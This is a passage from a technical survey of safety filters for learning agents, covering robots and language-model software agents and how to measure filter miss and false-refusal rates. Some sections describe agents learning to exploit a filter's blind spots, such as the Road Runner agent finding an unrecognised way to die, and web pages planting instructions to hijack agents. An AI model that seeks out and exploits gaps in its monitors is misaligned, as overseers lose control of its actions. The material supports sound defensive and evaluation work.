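Recording the proposed action works less well when the filter picks the closest acceptable action instead of braking. In this example, such a filter would reduce any acceleration above about 0.47 m/s² to that value, the most that still leaves the robot room to stop. Proposals of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 m/s² all have the same result, so the agent learns the same value for each. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). Many agents improve by changing their proposals slightly in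 whichever direction raises the estimated value. If every refused proposal has the same value, such an agent has no direction to follow, even when holding its speed would be better.

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction solves this:

penalty = w · ‖a − φ(s, a)‖².

Here φ(s, a) is the filtered action, and w sets the size of the penalty. With w = 1, the penalty is about 0.28 for proposing 1 m/s² and about 0.05 for proposing 0.7 m/s², so the agent learns to propose gentler acceleration.

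### Whether penalties help

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared four ways of recording an agent's actions for training, using a simulated drone that had to hover in place and five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and these agents had a higher average reward than agents without a filter. Recording the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, helped when the filter chose the closest safe action. It made learning worse when the filter substituted a random safe action, perhaps because the substitutes were so different from the agent's proposals.

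Penalties don't help in every task. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties clearly improved one algorithm's results at balancing a pendulum or a drone, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide. The same algorithm did slightly worse with a penalty in a navigation task where the shortest route ran close to obstacles. Near an obstacle, small random variations in the agent's actions can trigger refusals, so a penalty probably pushes the agent onto a longer route. A large penalty can also reward the wrong behaviour, such as a parcel robot parking in the middle of the room because none of its actions are refused there.

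Markgraf and colleagues also tested building the filter into the policy, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal affects the executed action. The aliasing remains, because small changes to a refused proposal often don't change the executed action, and the calculated effect is then zero. One algorithm failed to converge in several runs until the researchers added a correction. With the correction, the built-in filter matched or beat the ordinary arrangement, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

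### Filtering during training or only afterwards

A builder can train the agent in a simulator without a filter, then add the filter before the agent controls a real machine. This is simple, but the agent learns to rely on actions that the filter refuses. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show that a small drone trained this way followed its route poorly once a filter was correcting its actions. A drone trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the route.

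The filter also prevents failures during training if it works and each run starts in a safe state. A random starting state may be collision-free but already in the unsafe set. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore use their predictive filter to look for a safe plan from each proposed starting state, and draw another state if it finds none.

An agent trained behind a filter can become dependent on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the filter prevented every violation, but the trained policy was still unsafe without it. A penalty reduces this dependence, but the filter still has to stay in place after training, as with the Atari blockers.

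### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that a perfect filter doesn't limit how well an agent can eventually perform, though many researchers have assumed that any filter must. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if it keeps the system out of the unsafe set whatever random events follow.

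The theorem also assumes that every run starts outside the unsafe set, that the environment, rewards and filter stay the same over time, and that the rewards are bounded. Under these conditions, the agent never fails during training, and any algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment of this kind also converges behind the filter. If the resulting policy is within ε of the best possible return behind the filter, it is also within ε of the best return that any policy can achieve without ever risking failure.

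The proof compares two equations. For an agent behind the filter, the best achievable value of a state is

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)]],

where r is the reward, γ is the discount and s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. For an agent that may only choose safe actions, it is

V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]].

The filter outputs only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged, so the possible values of φ(s, a) in state s are exactly the safe actions. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set of actions. When γ < 1, they have only one solution, so the two values are equal.

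The comparison is with the best policy that never fails, so a policy that accepts an occasional crash might earn more. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, so aliasing can slow an agent down without contradicting the theorem.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. A small car had to reach a goal between pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall in the other. The researchers trained a fallback policy and a reachability critic, then built two filters from them, the first of which used the critic's score. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could stop without hitting anything.

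The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The critic-based filter had some, though fewer than two methods without a filter. Agents behind either filter ended with returns at least as high as those of unfiltered agents. In the circle task, agents behind the simulating filter learned faster and reached higher returns than all the others, probably because they spent less time driving into the wall.

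These violation counts cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps in which the agent learned its task. They exclude any crashes during the two million steps used earlier to train the fallback. The simulating filter could predict the car's movements accurately because the car was simulated too. On a real robot, errors in the simulator would cause the filter to miss some violations.

The theorem's guarantees do not hold for a learned filter. If the filter lets some unsafe actions through, the agent can fail during training, and the best policy behind the filter may be one that exploits this. If it blocks some safe actions, it may rule out the best safe policy. If it keeps learning alongside the agent, the agent's environment keeps changing and the convergence result no longer applies.

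### Learning from the task reward alone

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train an imperfect filter and a task policy together without a refusal penalty. A critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, and a second network learns to correct proposed actions. With Q for the predicted harm, where a positive value means a violation, the correcting network minimises

‖a_exec − a‖² + λ · max(Q(s, a_exec) + δ, 0).

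The first term keeps the executed action a_exec close to the proposed action a. The second makes the network avoid actions whose predicted harm exceeds −δ, where δ is a small safety margin. With a large λ, safety takes priority. If every action is predicted to cause a violation, the formula favours the one with the least predicted harm, so the filter needs no separate fallback at run time. The task policy is trained only on the task reward, and the filter affects that training by changing what happens when the policy proposes an action.

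The team tested FAITH on a simulated 29-joint humanoid robot that had to stay out of areas representing people. The table compares FAITH with no filter and with the safest setting of a filter based on a simple hand-written model of the robot's movement. Each row covers 4,096 runs.

| Task and filter | Runs without a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, none | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Walking, hand-written model | 99.95% | 2,182 |
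| Walking, FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Pushed, none | 21.53% | 123 |
| Pushed, hand-written model | 84.52% | 116 |
| Pushed, FAITH | 85.45% | 80 |

With FAITH, the robot kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter while walking. When a push was too strong, it let itself fall away from the protected area, which explains the lower return. The hand-written filter was almost as safe as FAITH in the second task, and it was correcting a policy that had never trained with it, so some of FAITH's advantage in the first task may come from training the policy and filter together.

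A test with a simulated car supports this explanation. A task policy trained without the filter and then run with it had a return of 9.0, compared with 19.2 when the policy and filter were trained together. The share of safe runs was also lower, at 98.4% compared with 100%.

FAITH doesn't make training safe. The filter at first leaves actions almost unchanged, and its critic learns from the resulting violations, so a builder would need a simulator for this stage. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real humanoid, but they didn't measure how often it failed.

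### An agent that finds the misses

A filter's miss rate, the share of hazardous actions it accepts, can rise during training even if the filter doesn't change. Suppose an early agent proposes 10,000 hazardous actions, and the filter refuses 9,800 of a common kind but accepts 200 of an unusual kind. Its miss rate is 2%. The agent learns from the refusals, and in a later period of the same length it proposes only 98 of the common kind but still proposes 200 of the unusual kind. If the filter treats each kind as before, its miss rate is now 200 out of 298, or 67%.

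In this example the agent causes no more catastrophes than before. The number of catastrophes also grows if the unusual hazards earn more reward than the safe alternatives, as in Road Runner, where the agent found a way of dying that the blocker didn't recognise. A refusal penalty adds to the incentive to seek out unusual hazards, because the agent loses reward for hazards the filter catches but not for those it misses.

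A later agent may have a higher miss rate than the one measured on an earlier agent, so the builder has to measure it again as the agent changes. The builder should also report the number of misses per hour of operation. Searching for misses deliberately is better than waiting for the agent to find them. It also helps to pause training and inspect the agent's behavior when its reward rises suddenly while the filter refuses fewer of its actions. The agent may have learned a better policy, but exploiting a miss would produce the same pattern.

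### Getting stuck and switching back and forth

A filter can leave an agent stuck by refusing the same proposal again and again, as happened to the planner in the maze. It can also cause chattering, a jerky motion in which the machine keeps switching between the agent's action and the filter's. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by how quickly the executed action changes, and found that training with the filter reduced it. For example, a robot that switches between accelerating and braking at 1 m/s² every tenth of a second changes its acceleration by 20 m/s² per second, compared with zero for a robot that brakes steadily.

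A filter can also adapt its strictness to the situation. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation at the University of Bonn, Elnagdi (2026) reports that filters with fixed settings often made robots too cautious and hindered learning. Elnagdi added a supervisor, a learning agent that adjusts the limits of a predictive filter while the robot runs. The supervisor reduced overcautious behaviour and how often the filter failed to find a plan.

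A supervisor that can loosen the limits can also cause misses, especially if its reward depends on progress. The builder should therefore let it choose only among settings that are safe enough on their own. For example, it might set a robot's minimum distance from a wall anywhere between 10 and 50 centimetres.

### Refused actions leave no evidence

When the filter accepts a hazardous action, the builder usually finds out because something breaks, but a false refusal leaves no such evidence because the robot never carries out the action. In the first section's example, the filter refused 5,093 actions, of which 98 were hazards. If the builder labels every refused action as a hazard and retrains the filter on these logs, 98% of those labels will be wrong. The new filter will learn to repeat the old one's false refusals and will score well when tested on the same labels.

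A refusal penalty makes it harder to find safe actions that the filter wrongly refuses. The agent learns to stop proposing these actions, so they disappear from the logs and the refusal rate falls. The filter then seems to have become less conservative, although it would still refuse the same actions.

The first remedy is to treat refused actions as unlabelled. The builder can then replay a random sample of them in a simulator, starting from the recorded state, carrying out the proposed action and then switching to the fallback. If the simulated robot stays out of the failure set, the refusal was probably false. The simulator has to be more accurate than the filter's model, or it will repeat the filter's mistakes, but it can take much longer over each decision because it doesn't have to run in real time.

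When no good simulator exists, a person can review a sample of the refusals, or the builder can let some of the refused actions through. Letting through a random 2% of the 5,093 refused actions would reveal many false refusals, but it would also let through about two hazards. This is acceptable when the agent is handling plastic cups or moving too slowly for a collision to do damage, but not when a single failure would be a catastrophe.

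### Aircraft and cars

The safety filters with the longest operating experience are mostly not learned. The US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the aircraft is almost out of time to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It is a predictive filter with one fixed fallback, and engineers supplied its model and map. It intervenes very late because pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

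Automatic emergency braking in cars is harder, because the system has to recognise obstacles from cameras and radar. Some systems use neural networks for this, but engineers generally write the rules for when to brake. In 2022, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that the cars had braked for no apparent reason. These complaints don't give a false-refusal rate, since many drivers never complain and nobody knows how often the same cars braked correctly. Needless stops would be even harder to count for a robot working alone, because it has no driver to notice that the way was clear and report the stop.

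## Measuring how often the filter misses

The simplest way to measure a miss rate is to give the filter a set of hazards and count how many it accepts. If it accepts none of 3,000 independent hazards, its miss rate is probably below 0.1%. A filter with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of this result, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05, so 0.1% is a 95% upper bound. With no misses, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of hazards.

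Finding the 3,000 hazards takes 300 million observations if one observation in 100,000 is a hazard, as it was for the Pong agent once it had learned to avoid catastrophes. At 0.8 seconds per observation, a person would need 7.6 years without a break to label them. Bounding the miss rate at 0.02%, which keeps the chance of a catastrophe over 50 hazards below 1%, takes about 15,000 hazards, or 38 years of labeling.

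### When the filter misses a few

If the filter accepts k of n hazards, the exact 95% upper bound is the largest miss rate m for which

Σ (n choose j) · mʲ · (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k.

The sum is the probability of seeing k misses or fewer if the true miss rate is m.

| Misses | Upper bound with 3,000 hazards | Hazards needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
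| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |

The builder has to choose the number of hazards before the test. Fixing each miss and retesting on the same hazards gives a bound on the miss rate that is too low, because the filter has trained on those hazards.

Estimating a miss rate precisely takes far more data than bounding it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples. For a miss rate of 0.1%, that means testing on about 100,000 hazards.

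The formula also assumes that the hazards are independent, but frames from the same episode are not. Suppose the 3,000 hazards come from 30 episodes, each with 100 frames of a robot heading for the same wall in the same light. If the filter flags the hazard in one frame, it will probably flag it in the other 99. In the extreme case where its output never changes within an episode, the test contains only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Drawing one hazard per episode, as in the maze calibration, avoids this.

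### Certifying a filter from whole runs

A builder can also count runs that end in failure, without deciding which actions were hazards. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) did this in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* for a simulated car that had to overtake a slower vehicle while another approached. They trained five reachability critics, each with its own fallback, and set the critics' thresholds by conformal calibration. The combined filter let the car's ordinary controller act if at least one critic rated the result as safe. Otherwise, it used the fallback of the critic with the highest safety score.

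To certify the combined filter, they run it from N independently drawn starting states and count the k runs in which the car collides or leaves the road. Their theorem describes the probability that a new run stays safe by a Beta distribution:

P(safe run) ~ Beta(N − k, k + 1).

In 50 trials, the car failed in 46% of runs without a filter and 4% with the combined filter. Two failures in 50 runs give a Beta(48, 3) distribution for the success rate, so there is a 5% chance that the true failure rate is above 12%.

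That 12% is also the exact binomial bound for two failures in 50. This is reassuring because the binomial bound is valid without setting the error level after counting k, as the proof does. The conformal result that the proof relies on requires a level fixed in advance.

The individual filters failed in 2% to 22% of runs, so the ensemble did no better than its best member. But 50 runs are too few to tell whether a difference of one failure is real. The ensemble's practical advantage is that nobody had to identify the bad filter in advance. The worst filter had the largest safety margin. Tabbara and colleagues think it switched to its fallback too often, in situations unlike those the fallback had trained on. A stricter threshold can cause more failures, so a builder has to test the filter and fallback together.

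The theorem applies to any filter, but only to runs with the same controller and the same distribution of starting states. If the agent is still learning, its controller changes and the certificate no longer applies. The failure rate per run also depends on how many hazards a run contains, so the same filter fails in fewer runs on an emptier road.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the amount of testing by drawing cases where a miss is likely more often than they occur in normal operation, then correcting for this with weights. If case x has probability p(x) in normal operation and q(x) in the test, its weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimated miss rate is

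(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · missᵢ,

where missᵢ is 1 if the filter accepts hazard i and 0 if it refuses it.

Suppose 1% of a robot's hazards occur on wet floors, and the filter misses 5% of these and none of the others. Its true miss rate is then 0.05%. In a test on 2,000 hazards sampled at their usual frequencies, the filter would miss one on average, and 37% of such tests would have no misses. If the builder instead uses 1,000 wet-floor hazards and 1,000 dry-floor ones, each wet-floor hazard has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each dry-floor hazard has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The filter misses about 50 hazards, all on wet floors, so the estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.02/2,000, or 0.05%. In about 95% of such tests, the estimate will be between 0.036% and 0.064%.

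Suppose the filter also misses every hazard involving a glass door on a dry floor, and that these make up 0.1% of all hazards. The true miss rate is then 0.15%. The 1,000 dry-floor hazards include about one glass door on average, but 36% of tests include none. In those tests, the estimate is still about 0.05%, and nothing in the results suggests that it is wrong. If the builder had tested only wet floors, the estimate would stay at 0.05% however many hazards the test included.

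### Learning where to look

The builder may not know which cases are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, learned this from weaker agents, which fail more often. Their method estimates how often a trained agent fails:

1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network f(x) on these records to predict the probability of failure from starting conditions x.
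3. Draw starting conditions as they occur in normal operation, and keep each one with probability √f(x).
4. Run the finished agent from the conditions kept. For each failure, add 1/√f(x) to a total.
5. Divide the total by the number of runs, then multiply by the average of √f(x) over normal starting conditions.

The square root accounts for chance during a run. If f is exactly right, this choice gives the most precise estimate possible.

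The tests used a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability.

| Task | One failure: random | One failure: predictor | Estimate: random | Estimate: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
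| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The gain is much smaller for the estimate than for the search, because the estimate has to cover every way of failing, while the search can stop at the first failure. Even so, random testing of the humanoid would have taken more than the roughly 300,000 episodes used to train it.

A filter's builder could similarly learn from the misses of earlier versions, but only if those versions fail in ways related to the current filter's failures. In Road Runner, the later agent died in a way that the blocker didn't recognise, and a predictor trained on the usual deaths might have given that kind of death a low probability. The test would then rarely include it, and most estimates of the miss rate would be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running a random test and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount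 of testing.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to much rarer events, estimating how often a language model produces a given kind of output. They alter a copy of the model to make that output common, sample from the copy, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They tested this on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, all of which they could check independently. For certain events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to alter the copy.

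These estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller of two models, 95% of repeated estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. One difficulty is that an output's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. If the original and the copy differ by 10% at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction, the final weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, and a single such output can dominate the estimate. Long robot runs with randomness at every step have the same problem.

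### A guaranteed bound from weighted tests

The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted results, because a weighted miss no longer counts as exactly 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that does. They draw a share α of the test cases from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from the normal distribution. This limits every weight to W = 1/(1 − α). With probability 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

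Z + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the average weighted result, V is the variance of the weighted results and N is the number of tests.

They tested this on a simulated car that had to brake behind another. A simplified model used a braking rate of 8 m/s², but the car in the test could brake at only 3 m/s². With N tests, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate was roughly proportional to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for direct counting. Ten times as many tests therefore reduced the gap by a factor of about 10 instead of about 3.

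The bound is less useful for very rare misses. With α = 0.5, N = 3,000 and no misses, the last term alone gives a 95% bound of 0.57%, almost six times the 0.1% from direct counting. Importance sampling can find misses and estimate their frequency with far fewer tests, but ruling out misses nobody has seen still takes many tests.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Splitting, a method from 1951, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more likely events. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a version that chooses the stages automatically. For a robot that may hit a wall, it works as follows:

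1. Run 1,000 simulations with the filter on and record how close the robot comes to the wall in each.
2. Keep the 100 closest runs, and call the largest distance among them d₁.
3. Copy these runs until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, rejecting changes that keep the robot further than d₁ from the wall.
5. Repeat with smaller distances d₂, d₃ and so on, until at least a tenth of the runs end in a collision.

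The probability of a collision is the product of the shares at each stage:

P(collision) = P(d < d₁) · P(d < d₂ | d < d₁) · … · P(collision | d < d_K).

If five stages each keep a tenth of the runs and 30% of the final runs end in a collision, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the computation required grows with the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the probability being estimated. Estimating a probability of one in a million therefore takes six stages instead of the three needed for one in a thousand, whereas direct counting takes a thousand times as many runs. Companies that test self-driving cars use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026).

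Splitting needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure. Distance works for collisions, but there is no such score for dropping a cup, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) points out that too few runs at each stage can also make the estimate substantially wrong.

The worst errors occur when there are several separate ways to fail. Suppose the robot can hit the wall by driving too fast or, more rarely, by slipping on a wet patch. If the 100 closest runs in the first stage all involve driving too fast, every later run will be a variation on them, and the estimate will leave out slipping. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) reduces this risk by choosing stages that keep samples in several directions. Small random changes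 can also fail to reach a rare event. Yang and colleagues tested another method that explores by changing existing samples, and it found no events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for failures without estimating how common they are. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances, such as sensor errors, and tries to make the system fail. At each step it receives the reward log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of disturbance a, so it prefers plausible disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a penalty of

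α + c · d_min,

where d_min is the closest the system came to a collision, and α and c set the size of the penalty.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the driving software of a commercial truck. In simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. With adaptive stress testing, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision. A second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous errors, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car, and the team attributed the other five to the planner.

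The random test gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the crash rate, but only for the assumed errors, which the team chose as the largest a sensor specification would allow. Neither search shows how often the truck would crash on the road.

Adaptive stress testing found the most collisions but tended to settle on one pattern of errors, while the generative model found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur. A builder who relied on adaptive stress testing could fix that pattern and still have a filter with many other misses. Warner and colleagues mention that the reward can also favour disturbances unlike earlier ones.

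A builder can test any of these searches by planting a weakness in a copy of the filter. For example, they could make the copy accept every action near a glass door, then check whether the search finds the weakness and whether the estimated miss rate rises by the right amount. A search that misses a planted weakness would probably miss a real one like it.

### Whether adversarial training lowers the miss rate

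The failures a search finds can also serve as training data. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this at Redwood Research. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier rejected sentences in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote examples with injuries that the classifier accepted, and another language model paraphrased them. The contractors then used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the team retrained the classifier with the new examples.

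| | Before | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injurious examples | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless examples refused | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a miss by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made misses about twice as hard to find, but there is no evidence that it made them rarer in ordinary text. The filter missed two injurious examples both before and after the training, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate was 0.26% each time. Detecting a halving of the miss rate would probably have taken tens of thousands of injurious examples, and only about 2,400 (2.4%) of the 100,033 test examples were injurious.

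The time needed to find a miss also depends on who is looking. Researchers on the team used the same tool as the contractors and found more blatant misses. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests most of its weaknesses had been there from the start.

At such low miss rates, wrong labels matter too. Reviewers labelled 97,586 of the test examples as harmless. If ten of those were actually injurious and the classifier had accepted them, it would have had 12 misses instead of 2. It therefore makes sense to have reviewers recheck a sample of accepted examples, starting with those that scored closest to the threshold.

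It was acceptable for the classifier to reject a quarter of harmless sentences because the language model could generate another, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

### What to report with a miss rate

A reader can judge a miss rate only if the report includes:

- The agent whose actions the filter checked, including its version and whether it was still learning.
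- Where the hazards came from, such as normal operation, random actions or a deliberate search, and the number of hazards and misses of each kind.
- The upper bound or interval, with the number of independent hazards or runs behind it. If the test used weights, the report should also give the largest weight and explain how the builder chose the cases.
- The threshold, and whether the builder fixed it before seeing the test results.
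- The share of safe actions the filter refused at that threshold, with the same agent.

For Redwood's final classifier, the main result would read: "At a threshold of 0.0018, the classifier accepted 2 of 2,447 injurious examples from the story generator (95% upper bound 0.26%) and refused 24.5% of harmless ones." The times from the adversarial search belong in a separate sentence, with a description of the attackers and their tools.

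## Applying predictive filters to software agents run by language models

Redwood's classifier judged sentences in fictional stories, where injuries harm no real people. When a language model works as a software agent, a program carries out what it writes, so the model can click buttons, run commands, change code and send messages. The harm then depends on what the text does, which its wording may not reveal. A command to delete a folder looks much the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of someone's financial records. Most filters for these agents, which developers call guardrails, classify the text of a request or an action, but some recent ones predict the outcome instead.

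### What carries over from robots

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies Hsu and colleagues' definition of a safety filter to agents that read and write text. The filter still needs a forecaster, a threshold and a fallback policy. The paper's shopping agent fails if its cart costs more than the user's budget at checkout, so the budget minus the cart total measures how close the agent is to failure, as distance from the wall does for the parcel robot.

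A software agent can also be in the unsafe set. The shopping agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the budget is $50, the cart contains $120 of goods, and the five most expensive items cost $60 in total. The agent hasn't bought anything yet, but it can no longer avoid overspending.

The way filters correct unsafe actions carries over less well. A robot's action is usually a few numbers, so a filter can look for the closest safe action. Text has no comparable measure of closeness, because changing one character in a command can make it delete a different folder. So the filter often has to request a new proposal from the agent and check that one too.

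Software agents also seldom have a fallback as dependable as braking is for a car. Doing nothing is often safe, but not when an agent has moved only half of a customer database to a new server. Some steps, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

Harm may also depend on things the filter doesn't see. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python while setting up a programming project. The change gets the project's code running but breaks other programs that rely on the old version.

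In software, unlike in the physical world, a filter can sometimes test an action by copying the files, running the action on the copy and checking the result.

### An agent about to delete a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 20 GB on a work laptop, and the agent proposes to permanently delete a 30 GB folder of old videos. The filter uses a language model as its world model and gives it the command, the task, the user's safety rules, a list of files and the backup log.

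The model predicts that the command will free enough space, but that nobody will be able to restore the videos, because the backup log doesn't include them. The file list also contains a script that uses the videos once a year. The model estimates a 30% probability that someone will need the lost files. This is above the 2% threshold, so the filter blocks the command.

The filter now needs a replacement for the action. Doing nothing is safe but leaves the disk full, and moving the folder to the recycle bin, though reversible, frees no space. The filter sends its reasons to the agent, which proposes copying the folder to a company server, checking the copy and only then deleting the original. The filter also checks this proposal, since the server might be open to people who shouldn't see the videos. It finds no such problem and predicts a 1% risk of losing files that someone needs, so it accepts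 the proposal.

Now suppose the script is on a colleague's computer and reads the videos over the network. The file list doesn't show this, so the model estimates a 1% risk for the original command and the filter lets the agent delete the folder. A better forecaster can't make up for missing information. The builder could keep daily copies of the disk elsewhere, which would make many deletions reversible, or have the agent ask the user before any permanent deletion.

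### Asking, training or counting

SafePred works much like the filter in this example. It gives a general language model the contents of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety rules. The model predicts the action's immediate effects and its effect on the rest of the task, then lists the rules the action would break. Chen and colleagues avoid simulating several steps because errors build up from one to the next. A fixed formula converts the list of broken rules into a risk score. If the score is above the threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. The published algorithm has no fallback if every attempt fails.

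Pandya and colleagues used simulators to train their filter, ReGuard, a small language model that reads a description of the situation. It learns a safety value for each possible action, using the reachability calculation described for safety critics. Because it learns from outcomes such as collisions, nobody has to label text as safe or unsafe. When the value of the agent's action is too low, ReGuard substitutes its own action.

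ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard, forecasts by counting. In Wang, Wei and colleagues' *ProbGuard* (2025), an expert lists the yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the program counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

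P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Here nᵢ is the number of recorded steps from state i, nᵢⱼ is the number of those that led to j, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. Adding 1 gives every possible step a nonzero probability, even if it was never recorded. ProbGuard then calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold θ.

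Suppose a clean-up agent selected a folder with no backup 50 times in its recorded runs. It backed up the folder 45 times and deleted it immediately 5 times. The estimated probability that it makes a backup is 46/52, or about 0.88. If the agent is safe once it has made the backup, a filter with θ = 0.9 would intervene whenever the agent selects such a folder. But the filter would treat all folders without a backup alike, unless the expert's list distinguishes between them.

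### Misses and false refusals

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark in which agents use programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and a code editor. An agent based on GPT-4o broke a safety rule in 13 tasks without a filter and in one with SafePred. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, the share of tasks with a violation fell from 45% to 2%.

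The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is much weaker. In the 44 OS-Harm tasks selected for this kind of risk, such as storing a password unencrypted, the agent broke a rule in three tasks without a filter and in none with SafePred. With a general safety prompt instead of a filter, it also broke no rules but completed only one task. It probably completed 11 with SafePred. The paper reports a completion rate of 35%, which is not possible with 44 tasks and matches the rate for all 100.

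These figures aren't miss rates, because they don't show how many hazards the agent proposed. In a separate test on recorded steps from WASP, SafePred refused 4.5% of safe actions and gave the wrong verdict on 9.4% of all actions. If a share p of the actions were hazards, its miss rate m must satisfy

p · m + (1 − p) · 4.5% = 9.4%.

SafePred would miss 29% of hazards if a fifth of the actions were hazards and 54% if a tenth were. The text classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b refused only 2.5% of safe actions, but by the same calculation it missed more hazards than SafePred, whatever share of the actions were hazards.

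ReGuard also had a high miss rate. In a simulated driving task, it accepted 44% of the actions after which its fallback could not prevent a failure, because it overestimated what the fallback could do. It refused only 1% of the actions after which the best available fallback could have kept the car safe.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard on self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios, ProbGuard warned before every violation. With θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms in safe runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, one of them by a hundredth of a second. Several warnings came much earlier at higher θ, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

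### What happens after a refusal

ProbGuard's other test used a GPT-4o-mini agent on simulated household tasks. When the filter intervened, it either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions and let it continue.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
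| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

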